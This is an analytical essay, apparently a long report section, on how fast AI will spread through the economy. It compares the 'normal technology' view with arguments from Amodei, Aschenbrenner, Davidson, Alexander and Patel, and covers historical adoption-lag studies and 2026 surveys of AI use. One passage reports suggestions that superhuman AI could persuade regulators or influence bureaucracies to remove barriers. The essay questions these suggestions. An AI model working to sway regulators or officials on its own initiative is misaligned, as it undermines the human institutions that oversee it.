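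The normal-technology view may be hard to prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say that its core is an account of how technology affects society, not a prediction of any specific impact, and they accept that many readers find it almost tautological. Narayanan also expects AI to automate a growing share of human occupations. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this would be highly abnormal. The word "normal" rules out very little if it covers even that outcome.

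Economic data so far don't settle the question either. In 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the case for slow effects on jobs because, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount, GDP growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But Arnon's model, in which AI spreads through workplaces in less than two decades, also implies almost no visible effect yet.

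Narayanan and Kapoor have committed themselves to some predictions all the same:

- AI will continue to spread slowly in high-stakes work.
- The world in 2027 will look pretty much as it did in 2025.
- AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections.
- AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

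The predictions about forecasting and persuasion are the easiest to check, but they have little to do with diffusion. An AI could beat every human at predicting elections while hospitals and law firms still took decades to reorganise.

A better test may come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for evaluating AI agents. They plan to turn it into an early-warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They accept that crossing such a threshold would strain their claims about outside barriers much more. If output in that field then jumped within a few years, before firms or laws had changed much, it would be hard to keep calling the technology normal.

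## The view that AI will do the work of its own adoption

Some critics accept most of the history behind the normal-technology view. Electricity did spread slowly, and factory owners did have to redesign their buildings before it paid off. But a generator can't plan a factory, and AI might be able to. Their argument goes like this:

1. Earlier technologies took decades to change the economy mainly because people had to do the adoption work.
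2. AI can do a growing share of that work, faster and more cheaply than people can.
3. Whatever AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a regulator, won't take decades by itself.
4. So the delays of earlier technologies overstate how long AI will take.

Proponents rarely state the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Even if AI did all of a hospital's paperwork in a minute, the hospital could still wait years for approval.

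The delay at stake is mainly the one between uptake and economic impact, because people have taken up chatbots quickly without any such help. There are four versions of the argument, from weakest to strongest:

- AI makes it cheaper to integrate AI into a firm.
- Drop-in AI workers take over jobs without anyone redesigning them.
- New firms built around AI displace incumbents that adopt it slowly.
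- AI improves itself and helps to remove legal and political barriers.

### Cheaper integration

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast". In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave the example of a firm that has to rewrite old software before a new AI system will work. The AI can do the rewriting, but only after someone tells it to.

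Other steps have little to do with software. A large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before anyone there can use it. The company's leaders have to decide that the tool is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. Amodei says individual enthusiasts and startups adopt such a product many months before a large food company does. They all get the same product, so the difference in timing must come from the firms.

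Amodei has an obvious interest in predicting fast adoption, but he has also planned for a delay. Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two ahead. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026, and would reach $1 trillion after two more years at that pace. If Anthropic bought enough computing power for that level of revenue and then grew only fivefold a year, it would go bankrupt. Amodei thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could arrive a year or two after AI reaches the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center", or conceivably five. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* also allows for a gap between AI's capability and its economic effect. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but thinks AI may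 be more capable than everyone in only one or two.

On the normal-technology view, writing software is only part of the delay. Most of the steps on Amodei's list consist of people persuading or checking on other people, and writing code faster doesn't shorten those steps much.

### Drop-in AI workers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea of a drop-in worker. In *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), he compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee who had arrived five minutes ago and hadn't read the company's documents or talked to anyone on the team. GPT-4 could also think usefully for only the equivalent of a few minutes, and it couldn't operate a computer as a person does. He expected AI companies to fix all three problems by about 2027. The result would be an agent that joins a company, reads its files, messages its colleagues and works on its own for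 weeks to finish a project.

Aschenbrenner thought such an agent would be much easier to adopt than earlier, weaker models. A firm that uses a weaker model has to change its workflows and build software around it. That takes years, and the drop-in worker might arrive before the firm has finished. Economic value could then jump, which he called a "sonic boom" effect.

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already given a reason to expect this in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He pointed out that it is hard to automate a fifth of somebody's job, because the tasks depend on each other and on one person who knows the context. Firms normally solve this by reorganising, which typically takes decades. If AI goes from being able to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in a few years, most firms will never reorganise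 for partial automation.

If Aschenbrenner and Davidson are right, the economic data should look unremarkable until shortly before the jump. The normal-technology view also predicts unremarkable data, so a few quiet years wouldn't show which view is right. A firm that expected drop-in workers soon would also have a reason to put off integrating today's models, which would make adoption look even slower.

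Aschenbrenner limited the claim to jobs that people can do remotely, and accepted that regulation or social choices could easily slow adoption in medicine and law. As with electricity in factories, an AI that fits into an existing job may bring quick savings, but the larger gains may still require redesigning the work.

The writer Scott Alexander thinks AI is already human-like enough to skip much of the adoption work. He makes the case in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. A hospital that wanted a sepsis prediction tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire IT experts and send its doctors on courses. A doctor who wants to check a treatment plan with a chatbot can just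 type it in. Alexander compares this to a lawyer consulting a paralegal, which the lawyer can do without first reorganising the firm, even if the paralegal couldn't replace the lawyer.

Alexander, who is also a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says the number feels right for his colleagues in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the American Medical Association's survey, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. "Clinical decisions" is a broader category, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Bay Area doctors are also unlikely to be typical. Still, the doctors who do use chatbots started without waiting for their hospitals, which supports Alexander's point that chatbots need little adoption work.

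Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an AI assistant is easy to adopt because a professional checks its work, which is also why the assistant changes so little. Replacing the professional requires an AI reliable enough to work unsupervised and someone who will accept liability when it fails.

### Firms built around AI

If a large company can't reorganise, a new one might take its customers. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha summarises how Amodei's January 2026 essay answers the objection that adoption will be slow. Amodei agrees that slow adoption allows more time, but he expects startups to act as "glue" between AI and hesitant companies, and to replace those companies where that fails.

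A firm staffed mostly by AI could have advantages that no incumbent can match by buying software. Patel listed some in the January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*: AI workers can be copied, merged and scaled up. Such a firm could make a thousand copies of its best salesperson, which a company staffed by people can't do.

Replacing an incumbent still takes time, because new firms start small. A startup with 0.1% of a market that doubles its share every year needs nine years to reach half. If it grew as fast as Anthropic's revenue has, tenfold a year, it would need less than three. Few companies have grown that fast, and a company that treats patients or builds houses can't add customers as easily as one that sells access to a model.

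Alexander argues more broadly that the most aggressive adopters determine the speed of adoption and the most conservative ones hardly matter. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked in the wrong places when they studied tools for predicting crime or sepsis, because courts and hospitals are among the most cautious institutions. He notes that some government archives still resist computers, but says it matters more that the politician at the top won election by being good at Twitter.

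Whether this is right depends on what is being forecast. The boldest adopters determine when AI first does something dramatic, but its economic impact is an average over everyone. If firms that produce a tenth of a country's output doubled their production and everyone else's stayed the same, the country's output would rise by 10%. That is a large gain, within the range that Filippucci and colleagues project for the United States and Britain over ten years, but the cautious firms that produce the other nine tenths would still limit further growth.

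Proponents of the normal-technology view can add that new firms face the same regulators as old ones. A startup that wants to sell an AI-run medical device needs approval just as an established manufacturer does, and it may wait longer because it has no track record.

### AI that improves itself and removes barriers

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about how capable AI will become. It expects AI to start improving itself two to ten years after 2025, and to become so capable that arguments about what AI can't do no longer apply. Alexander therefore cares most about adoption by the AI laboratories, the government and the military.

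AI laboratories matter most because AI would do the research that improves AI there. They face few regulations, their staff are experts at using AI, and they already use their own latest models, so most of the reasons AI spreads slowly in hospitals don't apply to them.

Davidson had worked out how such feedback might go. When AI can do some of the tasks in AI research, researchers can spend their time on the rest. If AI does 20% of the tasks, this alone speeds up research by a factor of about 1/0.8, or 1.25. Davidson's estimate is 1.3, rising to 1.8 if AI does 40% of the tasks. Faster research produces better AI, which does more of the tasks. In his simulations, AI goes from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them about 2.5 times as fast with this loop as without it.

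How long that move takes depends on how much better AI has to get and how quickly it improves. Davidson measures both in "effective compute", which is the computing power that goes into training a model multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Over the decade before he wrote, effective compute in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year. He expected growth in spending to slow, but thought AI's help would roughly double the pace of improvement in both algorithms and the price of computing. On balance, growth would speed up to about 20-fold a year, or 1.3 factors of ten. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three cases:

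| Case | Improvement needed (factors of ten) | Improvement per year (factors of ten) | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |

These years measure what AI could do if people used it. The slides list as a limitation that the model "assumes no lag between developing and deploying AI". Davidson separately estimated how long adoption would take, assuming that AI remains under human control and does what people intend. He tentatively thought it would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, because of the usual delays, resistance from workers and organisations, and justified caution about handing decisions to machines. Davidson built a leading model of very fast AI progress, yet he expected adoption to take about three times as long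 as the progress itself.

Davidson counts AI as able to do a task only if a firm could profitably automate it with less than a year of engineering and rearranging workflows. So by the end of his three years, no single task needs more than a year of adoption work. Some of the remaining decade may come from firms working through their tasks one after another, but much of it must come from resistance and caution, which AI can't reduce just by working faster.

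Davidson suggests that a superhuman AI could persuade regulators, in good faith, to let people use it more widely, for example to cure diseases. Alexander says more bluntly that laboratories with superintelligent AI could use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. He also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025.

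The survey and the contracts show that officials use AI or plan to, but not that AI can change the rules. Many barriers exist because somebody benefits from them. A profession that would lose its income to AI may not give way to a better argument, and it can use AI to write its own arguments. Persuasion would work best where a regulator is honestly mistaken about the risks, and nobody knows how many barriers rest on such mistakes.

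Alexander also challenges the idea that real-world practice limits how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars took two decades, but he points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He concludes that the cars probably took so long because past AI learned inefficiently from data, which could improve. This is a good reply about learning, but an examiner can pass a teenager after a short test partly because society has a century of experience with human drivers. A new kind of AI driver would have no such record, however quickly it learned.

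Narayanan and Kapoor again reply that better AI methods don't speed up experiments on people. They also expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. Alexander agrees that it will, but notes that even rapid change looks gradual when viewed in small enough steps.

### Slow diffusion as a sign of missing capability

Patel believes that human-level AI would spread extremely fast, which is why he doubts that current AI is close to it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he says he thinks firms get so little value from AI outside coding because the models lack the necessary abilities. He calls the common explanation that technology takes a long time to diffuse "cope", a comforting excuse. In a June 2025 essay, he had already written that stodgy managers weren't the reason big companies were holding back.

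Patel compares adopting AI with hiring. Companies hire people all the time, even though it is slow and risky. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a company that had found a good one could run more copies without another interview. Patel concludes that if AI could do what employees do, adopting it should be easier than hiring. He also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that human-level AI could join an economy immediately, as skilled and enterprising immigrants do.

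The analogy with immigrants is good but incomplete. Even highly skilled foreign doctors and lawyers often have to requalify before they can practise. Immigrants also arrive in small numbers relative to the workforce and mostly fill existing jobs. If an economy's workforce suddenly doubled, it would need time to find equipment, customers and managers for the new workers.

Of the abilities AI lacks, learning on the job concerns Patel most. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a training process for every small task in every laboratory, whereas a human assistant learns from a few corrections. He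 expects AI to need another five to ten years to learn as well as people do. Amodei thinks there is a good chance of solving the problem in one or two years, and that AI could earn trillions of dollars even if it isn't solved.

Patel also compares the revenue of AI companies with the wages of knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He puts that revenue four orders of magnitude below what it would be if the models were as capable as those workers. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $10 billion a year within weeks of his essay. Even if the wages come to $50 trillion, that is one five-thousandth of them, not one ten-thousandth. The gap was still enormous, and Patel's main point doesn't depend on its exact size.

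If Patel is right, slow diffusion today is evidence that AI isn't good enough yet, and we can infer little from it about how better AI would spread. That would weaken a common argument for the normal-technology view, that because hospitals and law firms make little use of AI in 2026, they would be as slow to use an AI that could do the whole job. It would weaken just as much any claim that AI is already at human level and only needs time to spread.

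But slow diffusion doesn't support Patel's other belief, that human-level AI would spread fast. He assumes this in order to infer from slow diffusion that AI is not at human level. Somebody who thinks institutions would be slow to adopt even a perfect AI worker can blame the institutions instead. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post by another critic of Narayanan and Kapoor, treats slow adoption as a fact about institutions, not as evidence about the technology. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion.

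Comparing firms that have access to the same AI is a better way to separate the two explanations. Amodei makes such a comparison when he observes that startups adopt Claude Code many months before large companies. A lack of capability can't easily explain the difference, so some of the delay must be friction. But the friction he describes lasts months, far less than the decades that the normal-technology view predicts. Coding may be a favourable case for fast adoption, since developers like new tools and can test the results themselves.

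A third explanation is that nobody has yet built the right product. One reader of Patel's essay commented that Claude's models were much less useful for programming through a chat window than with Claude Code, which took serious engineering to build. Without Claude Code, people might have concluded that the models couldn't code well. Other professions may need a similar product. If so, much of the missing work is software engineering, the kind of adoption work that AI is best suited to do.

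## Whether the historical record can support a forecast for AI

The forecast that AI will reach a typical country around 2030 comes from fitting a line to the adoption lags of 31 earlier technologies and extending it to 2022, which is taken as the year AI was invented. The other two positions also rely on history, but only this forecast depends on the line being right. The forecast could be wrong because of what the lags measure, which technologies are in the data, or which year counts as AI's invention, though some of these problems are less serious than they look.

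### What a short lag would mean

An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country. In the United States, where OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI's lag is close to zero, so all the economic effects that forecasters want to date come after the lag has ended. The eight-year estimate measures how far the average country trails the place where AI began, not when those effects will occur.

By some measures, most countries have already caught up. Fink and colleagues report that the United States' share of worldwide generative AI traffic fell from more than 70% at launch to about 25% a month later. A defender of the extrapolation could reply that lags are estimated from the bend in the usage curve, not from first use, and that the curve might eventually show that AI arrived in, say, Nigeria well after 2022.

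Short lags may also matter more than the word "arrival" suggests. In the model in Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), the lag is the age of the best version of a technology in use, and it never changes. A country that got electricity 50 years late always uses equipment that is at least 50 years old, so cutting the lag to eight years would make it much more productive. But this benefit goes to countries that used to be late, so it doesn't help predict how fast AI will change the economy of a country that had it from the start.

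### Faster arrival, weaker use

Comin and Mestieri estimated the adoption lag and intensity of use for 25 technologies, comparing 17 rich countries with the rest of the world. They call the rich countries "Western", though the group includes Japan.

Adoption lags converged because they shrank faster outside the West. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was 0.76% shorter in Western countries and 1.06% shorter elsewhere. Intensity of use diverged, with non-Western countries' use relative to Western countries falling by 0.50% for each later year of invention. On the fitted line, non-Western countries use a technology invented in 1820 at 55% of the Western level and one invented in 1983 at 24%.

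Comin and Mestieri checked whether the divergence is a by-product of the shrinking lags, since the calculation of intensity includes a correction for late arrival. When they removed the correction, intensity still fell by 0.37% a year.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends in technology adoption into a growth model, it reproduced about three quarters of the widening. The late arrival of new technologies explains much of the nineteenth-century part, and weak use of them explains the twentieth-century part. During the twentieth century, new technologies reached poor countries increasingly quickly while those countries fell further behind, so a forecast of relative incomes based on adoption lags would have got the direction wrong.

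This pattern is arguably limited to poor countries, while most forecasts of AI's economic impact are about rich ones. Fink and colleagues found no trend in intensity among advanced economies and suggest that these countries make full use of technologies whether they date from the nineteenth century or the twenty-first.

That result is true by construction, as Comin and Mestieri point out in a footnote about their own version of it. Kilowatt-hours and tonnes of shipping have no common unit, so both studies express each country's use of a technology relative to the rich countries' average. On a logarithmic scale, that average is zero for every technology, so the trend across technologies is flat. The data therefore can't show whether Americans use new technologies more deeply than they used electricity when it was equally new, which a forecast for the United States would need.

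Fink and colleagues also found that the gap in use between rich and poor countries has narrowed for technologies invented since 1990. The average country in their data has an intensity of 110% of the advanced-economy level for 2G and 135% for 4G, but only about 50% for personal computers and 44% for the internet. The mobile figures count people who live within range of a network and then adjust for income, so a poor country with good coverage can score above a rich one. Mobile networks may have spread more evenly than computers did, but the gap closes only for the technologies measured by availability rather than use. A similar measure for AI would count everyone who could open a chatbot, whether or not they did.

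### Which technologies get into the data

Mobile networks are also the only evidence that lags have fallen faster since 1990. For advanced economies, that evidence is 12 estimates, which give a decline of 7.0% a year with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% range includes zero.

The full sample is also less precise than it looks. The regression uses 1,237 estimates from individual countries, but the year of invention varies only between technologies, so having lags for electricity from 73 countries adds very little evidence about whether later inventions spread faster. That question has to be answered from 31 data points, one per technology, and only three of those technologies were invented after 1990.

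A constant rate of decline describes recent technologies poorly. The separate lines for advanced and developing economies cross around 1980, and they imply that 3G should have reached developing economies about a year before advanced ones. When Fink and colleagues fitted lines to the mobile networks alone, advanced economies were about a year ahead. Lags that shrink at different constant rates must eventually cross, but developing economies can catch up without overtaking advanced ones.

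Young technologies also haven't existed long enough to show long lags. The data on 4G end in 2023, so its measured lag, counted from 2009, couldn't exceed 14 years, whereas cotton spindles had about two centuries to reach the slowest countries. A technology invented in 2005 that will take 40 years to spread isn't in the data, and leaving out such technologies makes lags appear to fall even if they don't.

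The cutoff can't explain the whole decline. If it had excluded many slow countries, the longest observed lags would be close to the maximum, but 99% of the countries with usable estimates had 4G within 4 years and 3G within 12, out of a possible 22. Lags also fell a great deal between spindles and electricity, both of which are old enough for long lags to have been observed. The cutoff is a bigger concern for technologies that are missing from the data altogether.

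Comin and Mestieri chose 25 technologies from a data set of 104, keeping those with broad coverage of rich and poor countries and records of their early spread. They assumed these were representative of all technologies invented in the period. But a technology that failed, or that only a few rich countries ever used, had little chance of being chosen. A forecaster can therefore use the sample to estimate when AI will arrive if it succeeds like the others, but not how likely it is to succeed.

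Epoch AI's household trend has the same weakness in a stronger form, because it includes only technologies that reached 70% of American homes. The chart behind it ends in 2005, so a product launched in 1990 had to reach 70% within 15 years to count. The rule excluded even the internet. It would have less effect on the time taken to reach 10% of homes, and that time doesn't fall even when Epoch AI includes the technologies that never reached 70%.

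Epoch AI acknowledges the selection bias but says it doesn't substantially change the conclusions. Excluding the internet, which spread quickly, probably weakened the measured trend toward faster adoption. The cutoff also can't explain why adoption sped up among older appliances, because an appliance launched in 1950 had 55 years to reach 70%.

Some of the filtering in the country data also favours the extrapolators. Only 57% of Fink and colleagues' estimates pass their quality tests, against 65% of Comin and Mestieri's. The pass rate is 39% for the three mobile networks, and for 2G 23 of 110 estimates pass. The 2G coverage data start in 2000, nine years after launch, when many countries were already past the informative early part of the curve.

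To pass the test, an estimated lag must be statistically significantly different from zero. A 50-year lag can pass with a margin of error of 20 years, but a 2-year lag can't pass with a margin of 3, so the test tends to throw out short lags. The regression then drops any lag of zero or less, because those numbers have no logarithm, which removes 8 of the 98 mobile-phone estimates that passed. Recent lags may therefore be shorter than the published averages, and lags may have declined more steeply than estimated.

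### Which past technologies AI resembles

Even if the line is right on average, the lags for individual technologies are often far from it. Based on the scatter of the 31 average lags, a rough 95% range for the lag of a technology invented in 2022 is 3 to 25 years. Lags typically differed from the line by about a third for technologies invented before 1950, but by a factor of two for later ones. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37, while 4G took 2.

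So a forecaster has to decide which of these technologies AI resembles. WIPO attributes the differences to features such as cost, the need for new infrastructure, and regulation. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval. Once farmers could plant modified cotton, it took about ten years to cover 80% of American cotton fields and five years to cover the same share in South Africa, partly because South Africa's approval process was simpler. Clean energy technologies have typically taken decades to reach even 1% of their market.

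Chatbots, which need no new equipment, clearly belong with the internet and 4G. But AI also includes software that reads medical scans, which needs approval, as genetically modified crops do, and driverless cars, which companies have to build and sell one at a time. A single lag for all of these would be an average of very different numbers. If we already know which applications need approval or new machines, the year of invention tells us little more.

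Some supporters of rapid diffusion think that advanced AI may not resemble any earlier technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes their argument that future systems could overcome their own deployment bottlenecks. They may be right, but we can't use past adoption lags to predict when a technology that breaks the pattern will arrive.

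### When AI began

Starting the count earlier can even put AI's predicted arrival in the past:

| Starting point | Year | Lag on the world line (years) | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, an early neural network | 1958 | 16.7 | 1975 |
| AlexNet, a breakthrough in image recognition | 2012 | 9.2 | 2021 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8.7 | 2026 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 8.4 | 2028 |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | 8.2 | 2030 |

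Dating AI from the perceptron is much as Fink and colleagues date solar power, from a silicon cell made at Bell Labs in 1954. They date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, but mobile networks from the first commercial launches, in Finland, Japan and Norway. Some of the contrast between slow green technologies and fast digital ones therefore comes from dating them from different stages of development. If AI is dated from the laboratory, as solar power is, it was one of the slow technologies, taking more than 60 years to reach ordinary users.

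Epoch AI reasonably replies that language models from before about 2020 were so much less useful than today's that it makes little sense to count those years as slow adoption. Counting from GPT-3 adds only two years to the time AI took to reach 100 million users, which still leaves it ahead of the household trend. Counting from the transformer doesn't clearly make AI slow either, because Google may have been using transformers in its search engine, with billions of users, before ChatGPT existed. These points support the claim that AI has spread quickly so far, but they don't settle the arrival date, which is still about four and a half years later if the count starts with ChatGPT than if it starts with the transformer.

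The start date matters just as much when comparing AI with particular technologies. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from the first usable product, which for AI they take to be GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Seven years later, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs. The internet had reached 42% of workers about six years after it opened to commerce in 1995, so by this count the two spread at about the same speed. If the count starts with ChatGPT, AI reached 45% in only three and a half years, much faster than the internet.

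GPT-2 is a doubtful starting point for measuring AI adoption, since few people could have used it for office work. But AI has spread faster than the personal computer from either starting point. Computers reached 46% of workers in 1993, 16 years after the first mass-market machines and 12 years after the IBM PC.

Esposito and Zhang also measure the time from a scientific or technical breakthrough to a usable product. This lag was fourteen years for electricity and about six for both computing and AI. It shortened after electricity but not between computing and AI, although three technologies are far too few to establish a trend.

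### How new technologies spread within the United States

Comparisons between countries leave out what happens inside a country that gets a technology early. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2024), Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues used job advertisements to study this. They searched about three million American patents for two-word phrases, such as "cloud computing", that appeared in influential patents but not in a large sample of pre-1970 English. They used Wikipedia to remove phrases that didn't describe technologies, which left 1,286, including smartphones and machine learning. They found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one.

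For each technology, they took 917 urban areas and divided each area's share of these advertisements by its share of all job advertisements. If the jobs were spread evenly, this ratio would be 1 everywhere, and their measure of concentration, the ratio's standard deviation divided by its mean, would be zero.

For the most commercially important technologies, concentration starts at 5.58 in the year when patenting takes off and falls by 0.068 a year. At that pace, the jobs would take 82 years to spread evenly. An estimate that follows each technology on the whole list over time gives 54 years. Both numbers are also extrapolations, because the advertisements cover only ten years and there is little data on technologies more than 30 years old. By 30 years, concentration has fallen by about a third.

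Perfect evenness is a strict standard, since even college graduates are unevenly spread, with a score of 2.90. A technology's score would take about 39 years to fall from 5.58 to 2.90, still a long time for technologies invented in the same country.

New technologies spread more slowly between industries than between urban areas, firms or occupations. Their concentration falls by 1.8% a year across urban areas, 1.6% across firms, 0.7% across occupations and 0.4% across industries, though the last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This matters for AI because a general-purpose technology has its largest effects once most industries use it.

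The education required for jobs involving a new technology also falls slowly. When a technology emerges, about 57% of the job postings that mention it require a college degree, and 30 years later about 50% do. Jobs that require less education spread between cities about 40% faster than highly skilled ones. This is partly because research and development jobs stay near where the technology began, while jobs that only involve using it move elsewhere.

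Job advertisements can make diffusion look slower than it is. Kalyani and colleagues acknowledge that employers stop mentioning a technology once they expect everyone to know it. An accountant can also use a chatbot every day even if the advertisement for the job never mentioned AI. Uptake can be much faster than job advertisements suggest, as in Anthropic's estimate that use of Claude per person could even out across American states within two to five years. But jobs that involve a technology are a more direct measure of its economic impact than accounts on a website.

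The study can't show whether newer technologies spread faster within the country. A technology's age is the current year minus the year it emerged, so the data can't separate the effect of a technology being newer from the effect of it spreading in a later decade. Adoption could have been slow on average and still have sped up somewhat.

### How much of the trend survives

The fall in arrival times looks solid. Comin and Mestieri re-estimated the lags in six other ways, including by letting the shape of the usage curve differ between countries and by cutting off the data once a technology became obsolete. The lags fell in every version, by 0.59% to 0.84% a year in Western countries and by 1.01% to 1.12% elsewhere. The selection problems cast doubt on the exact rate, especially since 1990, but only a very unusual set of missing technologies would reverse a decline from about a century to a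 decade or two.

The record of adoption lags gives good reason to expect new technologies to reach most countries sooner than they did in 1900, but it is a weak guide to what happens after they arrive. The lag data contain no usable measure of how deeply rich countries use a technology, and in poor countries faster arrival coincided with weaker relative use for most of two centuries. The eight-year lag is therefore not a reason to expect AI to transform the American economy by 2030, though it may do so.

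## How widely and how deeply AI is used so far

According to one survey, about six in ten working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2026, but it assisted with only about one in twenty of the hours that Americans worked. AI looks like one of the fastest-spreading technologies in history when measured by how many people use it, but it seems to have barely started spreading when measured by hours of work.

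### How many people use AI

Since August 2024, Bick and colleagues have asked Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI in a nationally representative online survey. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes the results, which now cover nine rounds and more than 40,000 respondents. In August 2026, 60.8% of respondents used generative AI for some purpose, and 40.5% of those with jobs used it for work. Bick, Blandin and Deming reproduce the question about work in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The 40.5% can therefore include people who use it only once a month for a task as small as finding a synonym.

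Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives a similar figure of 62% for personal and work use combined in May 2026. The lab compiles other researchers' surveys, including the one by Bick and colleagues, so the two figures probably aren't independent. Nearly 90% of users said they used AI every week, but only a quarter used it every day. That is about 56% of respondents weekly and 16% daily.

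Work use may have stopped growing for the moment. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. By August it had fallen back to its November level. With about 4,400 respondents per survey round, chance alone would rarely move the figure by nearly five points. Holidays or a change in who answered may have contributed. Overall use barely fell, so Americans don't seem to have given up on AI. One round isn't enough to tell whether the drop will last.

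### How many firms use AI

The best figures on American firms come from AI questions that the US Census Bureau added to its regular business survey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms tended to be large and employed 32% of workers, though not all of those workers necessarily used AI themselves.

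About 57% of the firms using AI used it in three business functions or fewer, which leaves about 8% of all firms using it in four or more. Sales and marketing was the most common function (52% of adopters), followed by strategy (45%) and IT (41%). Adoption was much higher, at 50% to 60%, among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

Bonney and colleagues also asked whether workers used AI for particular tasks, such as writing or searching for information. Workers did so in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Some employees evidently start using it before their employer does, though the reverse also happens.

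*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firm actively used AI. This is much higher than the Census figure, partly because the Census figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. But even the employment-weighted Census figure is less than half of 69%. Executives may also count a few employees with chatbot subscriptions as active use, while the Census questions cover specific functions.

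More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week. That is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, and most executives probably work longer than that.

### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys of American workers differ almost as much as surveys of firms. In *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, Chalfant (2026) reports a study by Gallup and two partners in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults in summer 2026 and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, using data from Bick and colleagues, puts use in the past week at 39.2%.

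| Share of US workers | When | What counted as use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.2% | May 2026 | Any use of generative AI for the job | Nordqvist |
| 40.5% | August 2026 | Any use of generative AI for the job | Harvard University |
| 45% | Summer 2026 | Use of AI for work at least monthly | Lazer and colleagues |
| 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 | Use of generative AI for work in the past week | FRED Blog |
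| 28% | Published October 2026 | Use of AI at least weekly | Chalfant |

The last two rows both concern weekly use but differ by 11 points, perhaps partly because the questions were worded differently. Someone who uses AI every other week has an even chance of having used it in the past week, but wouldn't say they use it at least weekly. The Gallup study also ran for two years, so some of its answers may be older.

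The surveys conflict on whether AI use at work is rising or falling. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, surveys by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues found it rising towards 50%, while one by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues found it falling. The lab's summary doesn't seem to take the August drop into account. Self-reports also miss AI that people don't notice, such as autocomplete in an email program.

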